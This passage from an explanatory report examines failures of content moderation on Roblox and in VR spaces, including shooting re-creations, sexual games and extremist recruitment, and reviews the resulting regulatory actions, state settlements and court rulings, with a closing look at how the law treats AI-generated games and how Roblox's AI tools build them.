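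Some mistakes also cost money directly. One creator paid 100 Robux for each sound they uploaded. Roblox later removed some of the sounds over copyright and did not refund the fees, so the creator lost about 1,000 Robux, or roughly $10.

Creators are also harmed when a platform fails to act. One interviewed creator sent Roblox a detailed comparison between their work and a game they believed had copied its style, but the company's legal agent saw no resemblance. The creator suspected Roblox did not want to lose the other game's revenue, though the interview offers no independent evidence of this.

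Some creators responded by avoiding anything that might get them banned. One uploaded clothes through a spare account to protect their main one. Using a spare account this way is understandable, but it makes an honest creator look more like someone hiding a record of violations.

Twenty interviews cannot show how often such mistakes happen, and the researchers heard only the creators' accounts. One creator praised Roblox's support staff for replying quickly but said there was little anyone could do to contest a ban.

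Creators in the EU have a right to more information, according to Roblox's *Changes We’re Making as The Digital Services Act (DSA) Takes Effect*. Roblox tells them the reason for a decision and whether automation played a part, and they have six months to appeal.

### What an outsider would need to know

EU transparency reports must cover the accuracy of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. The main document of Roblox's 2025 report gives no error rate and refers readers to a separate spreadsheet for detailed data. Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, gives a "possible rate of error" of 6.9% in its *Digital Services Act* report. That single figure doesn't show whether the software mostly misses violations or mostly blocks harmless content.

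To judge a platform, an outsider would need at least these figures:

| Figure needed | Closest published figure |
|---|---|
| Share of content and playtime that the platform checks | Roblox's goal of monitoring 100% of playtime, without the share it has reached |
| Share of all content that breaks the rules | Kaushik and Hasan's estimate for conversations in four Roblox games |
| Recall for each kind of content and language | Roblox's tests of its voice and personal-information classifiers |
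| False positive rate in everyday use | Unity's overall error rate |
| Number of people who encounter violations | Epic's estimate for Fortnite voice chat |

Epic estimates that fewer than 0.25% of Fortnite players encounter voice chat that breaks its rules on a given day. This is closer to what a parent wants to know than a count of removals, but Epic does not explain how it measured the rate. Roblox flagged 5,517 places and estimated in 2023 that users had viewed them about 87,000 times. That is an average of about 16 views each, though one popular place could account for most of the views.

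Neither Roblox nor Epic appears to publish the full set. A platform could estimate the share of content that breaks the rules by having people label a random sample. If the true share were 0.01%, a sample of a million messages would contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate the share to within roughly 20%. At five seconds a message, about 175 people could label the sample in a day.

The reviewers would have to be very accurate, however. If they wrongly marked one harmless message in 1,000, they would add about 1,000 false violations to the 100 real ones, so other people would need to check every marked message. Roblox has enough moderators to do this, but outside researchers would first need access to a random sample of its chat.

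## Where has moderation failed, and what do the failures have in common?

Outside researchers have no random sample of what Roblox misses, so most of what they know about its failures comes from individual cases. Journalists, campaigners and police usually found these cases by looking for them. The cases are therefore good evidence of how checks fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

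### Re-creations of mass shootings

In April 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism and tracks extremists, reported in *The Dark Side of Roblox* that a group calling itself Active Shooter Studios had re-created the school shootings at Columbine, Uvalde and Parkland as Roblox games. In the Columbine game, players could play as the two killers. In the Uvalde game, the creators had programmed child characters to hide under desks or play dead.

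The group had about 800 members in its Roblox community and 500 on its private Discord chat server. ADL does not say how many people played the games or how long each one was available. Roblox took games down, but the group kept finding ways to offer them, including in private instances where it controlled who could enter.

IBTimes UK reports that Roblox replied that users were "very unlikely" to be exposed to such content because of its safety measures. *Virtual Worlds, Real Threats* (Hamming, 2025) quotes a Roblox executive saying much the same in 2022. That may well be true of ordinary players, but ADL had asked what platforms were doing about private spaces. ADL acknowledged that Roblox, Discord and TikTok had acted quickly on the material it flagged.

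Other shooting games have appeared since.

| Game | Who drew attention to it | How long it was available | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creations of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | Roblox's moderators and people sharing clips | Roblox had removed more than 100 by the next day | 12 players in one clip |
| A mall shooting made by the Tumbler Ridge attacker, removed February 2026 | Forum users and internet researchers | Until the day after the real attack; start date not given | 7 visits, according to Roblox |
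| Sandy Hook school shooting, February 2026 | A user's report, then a YouTuber | One or two days | "Few" users, according to Roblox; over 350 visits, according to the YouTuber |
| Uvalde school shooting, April 2026 | The speaker of the Texas House | Not given | Not given |

The Sandy Hook game is the best-documented case, though Roblox and the YouTuber known as Schlep disagree about it. Roblox said that the creator uploaded it on February 5 and that the company removed it the next day, within five minutes of the first report. Schlep posted a screenshot that he said showed an upload on February 4 and more than 350 visits, according to MPR News' *Parents of Annunciation victim condemn Roblox over school shooting simulation* (2026). He also alleged that people had been repeatedly uploading the game for about a year. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Roblox had sent Schlep a cease-and-desist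 letter the previous August over his methods of catching predators.

Roblox's five minutes and Schlep's two days could both be accurate, because Roblox counted from when somebody complained. The 350 visits could also have come from far fewer people.

Roblox's chief executive said the company tries to block such games before publication, so the scan of the assembled game should have caught this one. The names of murdered children floated above the characters' heads, where a text scanner could have found them. The maturity label failed too. Connecticut's attorney general said Roblox had labelled the game suitable for players aged 9 and over.

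The Roblox games about Charlie Kirk's killing posed a different problem because a classifier could not have learned from earlier examples of the scene. Aftermath's *Why Major Events Like Charlie Kirk's Death End Up On Roblox* reports that the games appeared within hours of his death, and FOX 26 Houston's *Roblox removes dozens of violative experiences referencing Charlie Kirk* reports that Roblox said its moderators began seeing them that day. Clips on TikTok and X received thousands of views, so the footage reached people who had never entered the games.

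The psychologist Rachel Kowert told Aftermath that some people might make such re-enactments as propaganda and others to process what they had seen, while many just want attention. She argued that a platform should ban them all because it cannot tell these motives apart. Roblox's rules already forbid them all, so its main difficulty is finding them.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. IBTimes UK's *Canadian Mass Shooter's Roblox 'Mall Massacre Simulator' Discovered* reports that people searching the killer's online history afterwards found a Roblox game that simulated a mall shooting. Roblox confirmed to 404 Media that the killer had made it (*Tumbler Ridge Shooter Created Mall Shooting Simulator in Roblox*). Roblox told Global News that the public could reach the game by downloading a separate app, but would not describe what it depicted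 (*YouTube, Roblox say they deleted accounts tied to Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026).

An even harder case came to light in Poland in October 2026. Benchmark.pl's *Odtworzył szkołę w grze. Tak planował zamach* (2026) reports that police had traced 117 people after online threats and other signs of possible attacks, including a teenager who had allegedly rebuilt his school in Roblox while preparing a real attack. Since plenty of children might copy their school for fun, a moderator who saw only the building would have had no reason to remove it.

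After the Uvalde game became public, Roblox said it had removed the content and that it immediately bans anyone it detects uploading such material (Guo, 2026, *Speaker Dustin Burrows asks Texas House to investigate Roblox*). Roblox also wants its scene scanning to detect re-creations of real events.

Roblox has removed Holocaust-themed games before, but that has not ended the problem. It took down a simulation of Nazi gas chambers in 2022, and researchers found a game named after Auschwitz in October 2025, The Forward reports. The company told the newspaper that it strictly prohibits hatred of Jewish people and acts swiftly against it.

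### Sexual games that return

In some Roblox games, which players call "condo games", avatars undress and simulate sex. The journalist Burt Helm investigated them for several months and told CBS News that he had seen naked characters, as well as users trying to draw children into private conversations on another app. Roblox answered that it had "no tolerance for inappropriate content or behavior".

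The BBC also investigated these games and thought children were unlikely to come across one by accident, according to Fatherly. Roblox agreed, calling them "very rare and not easy to find". Reporters have confirmed that the games exist by visiting them, but we can't tell from those visits how many there are. A lawsuit described in Court Watch's *Lawsuit Alleges Roblox Hosted Digital Diddy Freak Off Themed Games* alleges that the number is "staggering" and that children as young as nine could enter one game used for simulated sex.

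A check on the published game may find little if the creator supplied only a house and the players create the offending scene themselves. Live moderation is more likely to catch the scene, but it has to do so before the players leave. Removing a game also does little if its creator can open another account and publish a copy.

In August 2025, The Capitol Forum's *We Created 95 Underage Roblox Accounts in 1 Hour* showed how easy it was to open accounts. The accounts belonged to testers rather than banned creators, and opening an account is not the same as publishing a game. Roblox introduced its stricter publishing requirements later.

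That month, Roblox also banned material that even implied sexual activity and promised software to detect scenes that broke its rules, according to PC Gamer's *Roblox changes policies on 'romantic and sexual content' and promises better moderation*. The changes came immediately after Louisiana sued the company.

By April 2026, Roblox was reportedly deleting the accounts of people who joined condo games, as well as those who made them. PCGamesN could not verify the ban notice behind this report (*Roblox is finally cracking down on illicit games*). Punishing visitors could shrink the audience even when the creators are unknown, but it would also penalise anyone who entered without knowing what the game was.

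### Hateful drawings in Spray Paint!

In Spray Paint!, players skate around a park and paint graffiti on its walls. The game had received more than a billion visits when CBS News investigated it in August 2025. Reporters found dozens of swastikas, at least a dozen instances of hate speech against minorities, and graphic sexual drawings, according to *Roblox, one of the world's most popular gaming platforms, bans hate speech*.

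Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, said she saw a swastika within three minutes of first entering. Her experience is an anecdote. The reporters' counts come from instances they recorded, but they do not give a rate, because CBS News does not say how many instances the reporters visited or how long they stayed. It also does not say how long the drawings remained on the walls.

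Roblox's chat filter would have blocked many of the words on the walls, but it did not check what players painted. A review before publication could not have caught them either, because the walls were blank when the creator published the game. Catching them would have taken live moderation by either the game's creator or Roblox.

Roblox told CBS News that it moderates the platform around the clock and takes "swift action" against violations, but acknowledged that no system is perfect. Players could also turn on a "safe mode" that hid drawings by anyone except their friends. Safe mode doesn't need software that can interpret drawings, but it protects only players who turn it on, and it removes much of the point of a public graffiti park.

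Roblox later began scanning scenes and excluded free-drawing games from its children's catalogues. The exclusion protects younger children even when the software misses a swastika, but 16- and 17-year-olds can still play those games.

Some graffiti would still be hard for any model to moderate. CBS News also found the words "I can't breathe", which George Floyd said as a police officer killed him in 2020. Somebody might write them in his memory or to mock him, and it may not be clear from the wall alone which they meant.

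### Harassment in virtual reality

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British and American nonprofit, tested VRChat in December 2021 and encountered potentially harmful content about every seven minutes, according to its *New research shows Metaverse is not safe for kids*. CCDH directed much of its criticism at Facebook, which listed VRChat prominently in its app store, but a separate company runs VRChat.

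In early 2023, when Meta was about to open Horizon Worlds to 13- to 17-year-olds, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) examined the platform. *Horizon Worlds Exposed* reports that other users routinely harassed minors and exposed them to adult content. CCDH took the presence of minors as evidence that Meta was already failing to keep them out.

The seven-minute figure cannot describe everyone's experience of virtual reality. At that rate, a person would encounter eight or nine incidents an hour, and if they occurred at random, only about one hour in 5,000 would pass without any. Yet in an earlier survey cited by Liao and colleagues, only 42% of social virtual-reality players had ever witnessed harassment. CCDH counted a wider range of content, which explains some of the difference. Its researchers may also have visited worse rooms than most players do.

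In a later survey of American teenagers, 44% had encountered hate speech in these spaces and 35% had faced harassment, according to Neuroscience News' *Youth Face Rising Risks of Harassment and Exploitation in the Metaverse*. Girls were more likely than boys to experience sexual harassment and grooming. The survey relies on what teenagers remember and count as harassment, so it cannot show how often platforms failed to respond.

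Checking worlds before publication would prevent little of this, since the harm comes from what people do to one another. Many teenagers in the survey did not use tools such as blocking and reporting. Liao and colleagues cite research showing that harassers often dismissed their behaviour as "just a game", and a warning from another study that VRChat's trust ranks may encourage players to mistreat newcomers, who start with low ranks.

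### Extremism and recruitment

Court and police records contain clearer evidence of extremists using Roblox than of extremists recruiting there. In November 2025, Singapore placed restrictions on a 14-year-old who had re-created Islamic State attacks in Roblox and another game, Gorebox, and used the footage in propaganda videos. His radicalisation had begun elsewhere, more than two years earlier, with an online video of fighting in Iraq, and he later spent about nine hours a day on a pro-Islamic State website, according to the Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Restriction Order under the Internal Security Act against Singaporean youth* (2026).

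Another Singaporean boy first encountered mass shootings at 12, through Roblox games that re-created real school attacks, including Columbine, and then searched for more information. He later came to support Islamic State and planned to stab people at his school in June 2026 (Chua, 2026, *Three self-radicalised S'pore teens detained, including 14-year-old who plotted school stabbing*). Someone at his school noticed warning signs and alerted the authorities, who arrested him a month before the planned attack.

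The boy also said he was bullied, and he found violent material through social media recommendations. His case supports the claim that a game can be a first step, but not that the game alone caused the plot. The online safety researcher Chew (2026) points out in *Banning Roblox may not be the solution to teen radicalisation* that separating adults from children in chat would not have kept the boy away from those games.

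Recruitment by other players is clearer in two German cases that Hamming describes. Older players used Nazi symbols in Second World War games on Roblox to build trust with 12-year-old boys, then invited them to Discord servers full of propaganda. The most serious grooming took place on Discord, where Roblox could not monitor it. Hamming's evidence for Minecraft is weaker, mainly a general warning from Canadian police that a violent network called 764 looks for victims there as well as on Roblox.

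Threats made inside a game can be hard to interpret, as the case of James Burger, a Texan high-school student, shows. In January 2025, another Roblox user alerted the FBI to his messages about attacking Christians, and Roblox's records helped investigators identify him. A federal judge dismissed the charges that December because Burger had been "speaking as a character" among other players doing the same in a virtual church, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Were Statements in Roblox Chats ... True Threats of Violence?* (2025). In March 2026, an appeals court reversed the dismissal and ruled that a jury should decide what the setting meant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roblox User's Virtual Threats Deserve Jury Trial, Court Says* (2026).

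Some extremist material needed little interpretation. *Youth Radicalisation in the Gaming Sphere* (Schlegel, 2025) describes 350 posts and profiles that researchers collected from public parts of Roblox between April and June 2025. They classified 206 as antisemitic and 175 as far-right, with some in both groups. They were looking for such material, so these numbers do not show how common it is. But they found games with openly racist titles through simple keyword searches, and one creator had put the word "propaganda" in the name of a shirt.

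Roblox says it has zero tolerance for extremist content, and it runs a programme for trusted organisations to report terrorist material. Hamming considers Roblox one of the gaming companies most committed to safety, despite the cases he describes.

### Which explanations does the evidence support?

Some of these failures clearly happened because moderation checked each part separately. In Spray Paint!, Roblox filtered the words players typed but not the same words on a wall. Schlegel and her co-authors similarly recommend judging a user's whole profile, since a flag that is legal to display means more beside a username containing a Nazi code. This explanation is plausible but unproven for the shooting re-creations. Chew argues that Roblox should explain how such games passed moderation and whether it recommended them to players. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the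 software examined the complete scene and failed to flag it, or never examined it.

This explanation does not cover every failure, because some checks missed things that were visible in a single part of a game. A moderator would not need to understand the whole world to question a game with "Racism" in its title.

The offending drawings in Spray Paint! certainly appeared after the game was approved, because players made them while playing. Harassment in virtual reality also begins only after people enter. But none of the accounts of the Sandy Hook game suggest that its creator published a harmless version and changed it later. If the first version already contained the massacre, checking updates more often would not have helped.

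There is good evidence that forbidden games and the groups behind them return. ADL documented a group that continued through repeated removals, and Kaushik and Hasan found that a few persistent users were responsible for most of the harmful chat in their sample. There is weaker evidence that banned creators come back under new accounts. Hawley and Durbin (2026), two US senators investigating Roblox, asked the company for any analysis of how quickly banned users register again. Such an analysis would be much more informative than counting how many accounts a tester can open.

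Schlegel and her co-authors also found extremist games that were still available after their creators' profiles had disappeared, though they could not tell whether Roblox or the creators had deleted the profiles. In another case, according to Roblox's *Update on the Investigation of TheOfficialTeddy* (2025), Roblox banned the creator and the groups they owned, and made their games unplayable until it could find an owner who would follow the rules. A platform could do this routinely after serious violations, but a mistaken ban would then take down more innocent work.

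If Roblox's account is right, the delay in the Sandy Hook case came before the first report rather than during the handling of reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2023) asked Roblox for the average time between posting and removal, which would include that delay.

Games with tiny audiences may never produce a report. If one visit in 100 led to a report, a game with 350 visits would have a 97% chance of receiving at least one, but a game with seven visits would have only a 7% chance. The real chance may be lower still, because people who look for a massacre game are unlikely to report it. Slow responses better explain failures to stop harassment in virtual reality, where even a few minutes can be too long. Roblox also acknowledges that investigating creators can take time.

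Unclear context explains the disagreement over Burger's threats, and could explain mistakes about graffiti or a copy of a school. But Roblox's rule against re-enacting real attacks clearly covered a Sandy Hook game, so unclear context does not explain why that game stayed available. A more precise rule would not have helped the software recognise the building.

Critics mostly infer commercial motives. Hawley and Durbin wrote that Roblox "appears to prioritize revenue and engagement metrics" over children's safety. They noted that Roblox reported 65,381 cases of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, up from 24,522 the year before. More abuse could explain that increase, but so could better detection, since Roblox had introduced its Sentinel detection system in late 2024. The increase alone does not show that the company tolerated abuse to make money.

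In 2024, the short seller Hindenburg Research made a similar charge in its report *Roblox*, after finding more than 900 variations of the name Jeffrey Epstein among Roblox usernames. Anyone could check those names, and they show that Roblox's username filter was weak, but they aren't evidence of a motive. Hindenburg also had a financial interest in the charge, because short sellers profit when a company's share price falls.

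The commercial explanation also fits some cases better than others. A game with seven visits earns Roblox almost nothing, so the company had little reason to keep it. Spray Paint! had more than a billion visits, and restricting it could have driven players away. Easy registration can bring in customers, though it can also let banned users back in. The explanation fits less well with Roblox's later decisions to require age checks, which reduced chat, and to close its unrated games, although it was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators.

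Roblox's internal records could reveal more about why moderation failed than more examples of bad games would. Senators Hawley and Durbin asked the company for its estimates of what stricter account checks and other obstacles for users would cost it. Those records could show whether executives rejected a measure to avoid losing revenue, even though they believed it would protect children.

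## What have regulators and courts required, and do the laws reach AI-generated worlds?

In 2026, Roblox promised regulators and US states many changes. Most concern which adults can contact children, and fewer concern the games themselves. The lawsuits against the company are mostly at an early stage, so their accusations have not been proven.

### What Australia's regulator found

In September 2025, Roblox made nine safety commitments to the regulator eSafety, such as making the accounts of under-16s private by default. eSafety announced in *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming* that it would directly test whether the company had kept them.

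In August 2026, eSafety reported that the tests had found gaps. Adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games. Anyone on Roblox could see a child's profile and list of connections, and the child could not hide them. Roblox's age limits on in-game chat did not block contact through connection requests or forums, which are separate from that chat.

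eSafety's announcement does not give the number of test accounts or how often contact succeeded. The tests therefore show what adults could do, not how many did it. But a missing restriction is much easier to prove than an error rate, because a single successful request shows that the software allows it.

Roblox maintained that it was meeting its legal obligations, but it gave eSafety an undertaking, which is a promise that a court can enforce. The undertaking lasts three years, according to *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia* (Sinha, 2026). Roblox had three months to stop adults from contacting children they don't know without parental consent, make children's accounts private by default, and tell users the outcome of their complaints. It must also hire an independent auditor to assess its safety measures, including its age checks. This is the first such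 audit eSafety has required under Australia's Online Safety Act.

If Roblox breaks the undertaking, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to order it to comply. Breaking the underlying codes and standards can bring civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming*. DW reports that eSafety has also sent several gaming companies legally enforceable requests for details of their safety systems, staffing and moderation.

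### What Ofcom asked, and how Roblox answered

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and to take proportionate measures against them. Platforms must repeat the assessment before any significant change to the service. They must keep pornography and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders away from under-18s altogether, and must not push violent or abusive content to children in their feeds. Ofcom's codes recommend ways to meet these duties. A company can choose other measures, but must record how they meet the duties.

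In March 2026, Ofcom (2026) asked Roblox and five social media services for strict controls to stop strangers from contacting children. It also demanded an end to "product testing on children", meaning launching new features, especially AI tools, before assessing their risks. Its other demands, for safer feeds and proper enforcement of minimum ages, mattered less for Roblox, which has no endless feed and accepts children from the age of 5.

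Roblox pointed to its age checks for chat but argued that neither the Act nor Ofcom's children's code specifically required it to use "highly effective age assurance", the legal term for reliable age checks. Ofcom welcomed Roblox's limits on contact but replied that they would work robustly only with such checks.

Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) lists Roblox among the companies that committed to notify the regulator after assessing a significant change. In its letter, however, Roblox promised only to "endeavour" to do so. The law requires companies to assess such changes but not to notify Ofcom. Roblox wrote that it considers AI risks before significant launches, but the public version of its letter leaves out how the process works.

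Roblox made new commitments to use age checks to ensure that it suggests only games suitable for a player's age, and to let parents switch off direct chat entirely for under-16s. Ofcom stressed that it was not judging in its report whether any company had complied with the Act.

Ofcom's survey of children in late 2025 put recalled exposure to harmful content on Roblox at 25%, the same as on WhatsApp. The survey came before Roblox's age checks for chat, so it cannot show whether they helped.

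### What the US settlements require

Several US states have settled with Roblox.

| State | Date in 2026 | Roblox's financial commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | April 15 | $12.5 million |
| Alabama | April 21 | $12.2 million |
| West Virginia | April 21 | $11.1 million |
| Mississippi | June | $14 million |
| Kansas | September 29 | $10.3 million |

Roblox agreed to pay $35.8 million to three states (Insurance Journal, *Roblox Settles With Three States For $35.8 Million Over Child Safety*, 2026), $14 million to Mississippi (KFBK News Radio, *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million*, 2026) and $10 million to the Kansas attorney general's office (KSL, *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M*). The total is about $60 million, part of it spread over several years. For a company with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue, the settlement conditions probably matter more than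 the money.

In the Nevada Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2026), Roblox agreed to six years of conditions without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. It must keep its age checks for chat and its limits on chat between adults and under-16s, and leave minors' messages unencrypted. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Legal Agreement with Roblox* (2026) describes age verification for "all users", but the judgment requires it only for chat. Users who skip the check get a restricted selection of games.

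Some conditions address the failures described in the previous section. Roblox must check games and assets before and after they go live. It must make publishing harder for bad actors, for example by requiring ID, and penalise creators who misdescribe their games. It must also try to stop people who committed severe violations from returning, possibly by blocking their devices even after a factory reset.

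None of these conditions sets a minimum accuracy. A weak scan before publication could satisfy the wording, although under the judgment courts should interpret it in light of its purpose of improving child safety. Roblox must regularly test its chat filter for minors, but the required public report need only cover its moderation practices and statistics such as penalties and appeals, not recall or false positive rates.

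The state will learn more than the public. Roblox must send it confidential yearly reports that include figures on how well the age checks perform. An executive must certify compliance under penalty of perjury. An independent assessor approved by the attorney general will look for weaknesses and report them to the state.

For four years, Nevada can also claim any materially stronger protection for children that Roblox grants another state in a similar settlement, so later settlements elsewhere can affect children in Nevada. For example, Roblox's agreement with the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) requires it to warn minors about strangers before their first private chat and repeat the reminder at least every three months. Nevada's agreement requires only the first warning. Kansas can collect $10 million if Roblox does not comply. The South Dakota Attorney General's Office also has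 an agreement with Roblox.

### Which claims can go to court

Roblox's main defence in American courts is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content. Plaintiffs often try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design instead.

The Iowa District Court for Polk County's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) decided which of the state's claims against Roblox could proceed. Iowa accused Roblox of unfair practices and of misleading parents, and the judge had to assume that the state's allegations were true.

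| Dismissed | Allowed to proceed |
|---|---|
| Insufficient content moderation | Weak age checks and parental controls |
| Failure to ensure age-appropriate content | Letting adults and children communicate by default |
| Ways around the chat filter | Failure to warn of known risks |
| Generally addictive gameplay | Addictive or misleading use of in-game currency |
| | False statements about safety |

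The judge reasoned that Roblox could fix the first three problems only by moderating more, and that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish. Roblox could, however, add an age check without changing any user's game. If other courts follow this ruling, a platform's failure to find a massacre game would be among the hardest things to sue over.

A platform can still be liable for what it tells parents about moderation. Iowa alleges that Roblox falsely promised a "safety review of every uploaded image, audio, and video file". The judge treated this as a specific promise, unlike a general aim to keep users safe, which would not create liability on its own. This distinction may lead companies to make fewer specific claims, leaving outsiders with less to check.

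A federal court drew a similar distinction about money in a case over casino-style games. According to Meta (2026), which is appealing, the court held that Section 230 protected Meta when it hosted and promoted the games but not when it facilitated purchases inside them. By that reasoning, a platform that handles payments for Harbour Run's mystery parcels could be more exposed than one that only hosts the game. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that a California judge tentatively refused in February 2026 to dismiss claims about TikTok's addictive features.

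Los Angeles County alleges that Roblox put profit and growth ahead of children's safety. On August 31, 2026, a judge denied two of Roblox's attempts to end the suit, according to *LACo Avoids 2 Challenges Against Roblox Over Child Exploitation Claims* (2026). He found that the county had shown "a probability of success on the merits", which allows the case to continue but does not make Roblox liable. The ruling still had to be finalised, and Law360's *Roblox Struggles To Shake LA County Public Nuisance Suit* describes a further hearing at which the judge "appeared poised" to reject the company's arguments.

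Roblox disclosed on April 30 that it faced online safety suits from seven states (Swift, 2026, *Roblox feels regulatory pain in its pocketbook as age-gating slows growth*). The Arkansas Attorney General's *Complaint for Damages* (2026) followed in June and also names Discord. The Nebraska Attorney General alleges that Roblox made dozens of false statements about safety and that its recent changes are "far too little and far too late".

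Families have also sued. The *Transfer Order* (2025) from the JPML, the panel that groups related federal cases, sent 31 private suits to one judge in San Francisco, and more are likely to follow. Roblox has tried to move some disputes into private arbitration, which its terms of service require. A California judge refused to send one alleged abuse case to arbitration, according to 6abc's *Judge rules against Roblox, keeping alleged abuse case in the public eye*.

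### When a user publishes a game that AI wrote

Suppose an AI model writes all of Harbour Run from a prompt and the creator publishes it. Or suppose a company's model generates a private harbour that one player explores alone. Courts have hardly tested either case, so these are the most likely readings of the rules.

| Rules | A user publishes an AI-written game | A model generates a private world |
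|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered as user-generated content | Mostly outside, except for pornography |
| EU Digital Services Act | Covered | Uncertain on a platform; probably outside in a separate app |
| US Section 230 | Protects the host, unless its own AI helped create the harm | Probably protects the company much less |
| Nevada settlement | Covered | Probably covered, but only on Roblox |

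Britain's Online Safety Act counts content that a user makes with an automated tool as user-generated, so it treats the published game as the creator's. Ofcom confirmed in an open letter in November 2024 that it regulates AI-generated material shared by users in the same way as human-made material. The Act applies even if only one other user could encounter the game, so sharing Harbour Run with a single friend would count.

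The EU's Digital Services Act covers services that store information for their users, however the users made it. These services must let people report illegal content and must explain their decisions to remove content. They are generally not liable for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they learn of it. Online platforms, which also show users' content to the public, have further duties, including ensuring a high level of safety for minors. "Public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, so a game open only to ten invited testers would probably not count as an online platform, although the rules on stored content would still apply.

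In the United States, whether Section 230 protects a platform from liability for an AI-generated game may depend on whose AI made it. The law covers only information provided by someone else, and the Iowa District Court for Polk County cites an earlier ruling that a website is not protected for content it is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating. If the creator used another company's model and uploaded the result, Roblox would be in much the same position as with a handmade game. If the creator used Build, Roblox's own AI tool, someone could argue that Roblox helped make the game.

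Roblox's strongest reply would be that the tool only did what the creator asked. That would be more convincing if the creator had requested a massacre than if they had requested a harbour and the model had added hateful flags by itself. Records of prompts and outputs could therefore become important evidence.

### When a model generates a private world for one user

A private world has no strangers, so nobody can use it to groom the player. Many of the measures that eSafety, Ofcom and the states obtained would make little difference there. The model could still show a child graphic violence or encourage self-harm.

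Most of the Online Safety Act's content duties would not apply to a private AI-generated world, because no other user could encounter it. In December 2025, Ofcom said that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites, and it cannot generate pornography. A private world model that meets the same conditions also appears to fall outside the Act. If the model could produce pornographic images, its provider would need highly effective age checks. If the player shared a recording of the world on a platform, it would become user-generated content.

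The British government announced in February 2026 that it wanted to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Depending on its wording, such a change might not cover world models, because a generated world may have no characters to talk to.

The EU's rules for stored content also fit AI-generated worlds poorly, because they cover material that a user provides, and here the company's model produces the scene. The company might therefore lose the usual protection from liability. On a platform such as Roblox, the duty to keep minors safe applies to the service and could arguably extend to private worlds within it. A separate app that showed nothing to the public would probably not have that duty.

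American law could be stricter on an AI-generated world than on a handmade game. The player supplies a prompt, but the company's model chooses almost everything on the screen, so the company would struggle to argue that the content came entirely from someone else, as Section 230's protection requires. Without that protection, a plaintiff would still have to prove that the company broke a law or caused harm, and the company could argue that the First Amendment protects the world as speech.

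Nevada's settlement defines content unusually broadly, to include whatever users "otherwise generate through" Roblox, even if they don't publish it. But the checks it promises before a game goes live require a finished game. If a world is generated as the player moves, Roblox could check only the prompt, the model or each new scene.

The EU's AI Act applies in both cases, but it mainly requires disclosure. Companies whose models generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a way software can detect. This duty clearly covers a world model's video, but it is less clear whether it covers a generated 3D shape. It took effect on August 2, 2026 for newly released systems. The European Commission had proposed giving older systems more time, so their deadline may be later.

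People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. To count as a deepfake, content must resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. A photorealistic re-creation of a school shooting might qualify, but one made of obvious toy figures would not. Neither label would make the re-creation acceptable or keep children out of it.

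### How the law treats AI characters

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Their operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

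The law exempts a video game character only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or sustain a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game. A harbour master who can talk only about parcels and storms is exempt, but one built on a general language model might also discuss a player's loneliness and would then lose the exemption.

Losing the exemption would not automatically make the harbour master a companion chatbot. He could hardly sustain a relationship with players if he forgot them after every delivery. But the law would probably apply if he remembered that a child was lonely and asked about it the next day. The responsible operator is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to the user. On Roblox, that could be the creator who put the character in the game, Roblox itself, or both.

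The EU's AI Act has no similar exemption for games. Providers whose AI systems interact with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It usually is obvious in a single-player game. In Harbour Run, however, the avatar beside the AI harbour master might belong to a real person, and a child could easily confuse the two.

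## What changes when AI writes the game?

An AI-written Roblox game has the same kinds of objects and scripts as one a person built in Studio and runs on the same engine, so the platform can inspect it in much the same way. But with AI, people can make far more games and know much less about what is in them.

### From a prompt to a running game

Build is Roblox's AI creation tool, a tab in its mobile app. A user describes a game, and AI models produce its rules, characters, scenery, sound and achievements, according to Roblox's *Create games with Build*. The user can play the result straight away and ask for changes in further messages, such as bigger coins or slower enemies.

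Build shares its models with Roblox Studio, where the process is easier to follow. Studio's AI assistant first examines the existing project, asks questions and writes a plan that the creator can edit. According to Yelzkizi's *Roblox Releases Agentic AI Tools for Creators*, a plan for a medieval village might begin with terrain and houses, then add characters, and end with scripts that let players interact with them.

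When AI writes the game, models make the objects. Cube, Roblox's model for generating 3D content, can turn a phrase such as "red fishing boat" into a boat that a player can drive. GamesBeat's *Roblox launches 4D Creation into open beta to bring dynamic objects* explains that Cube does this with schemas, which define how a kind of object divides into parts and how those parts behave. A boat's schema might include a hull, a rudder and a propeller.

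A model also writes the scripts. If the creator of Harbour Run asks for ten coins per parcel, the model writes a short program that detects a boat at the right pier and adds ten to the player's total. The boat, the pier and the script are then part of the game's data model, and the engine usually runs them without further help from AI.

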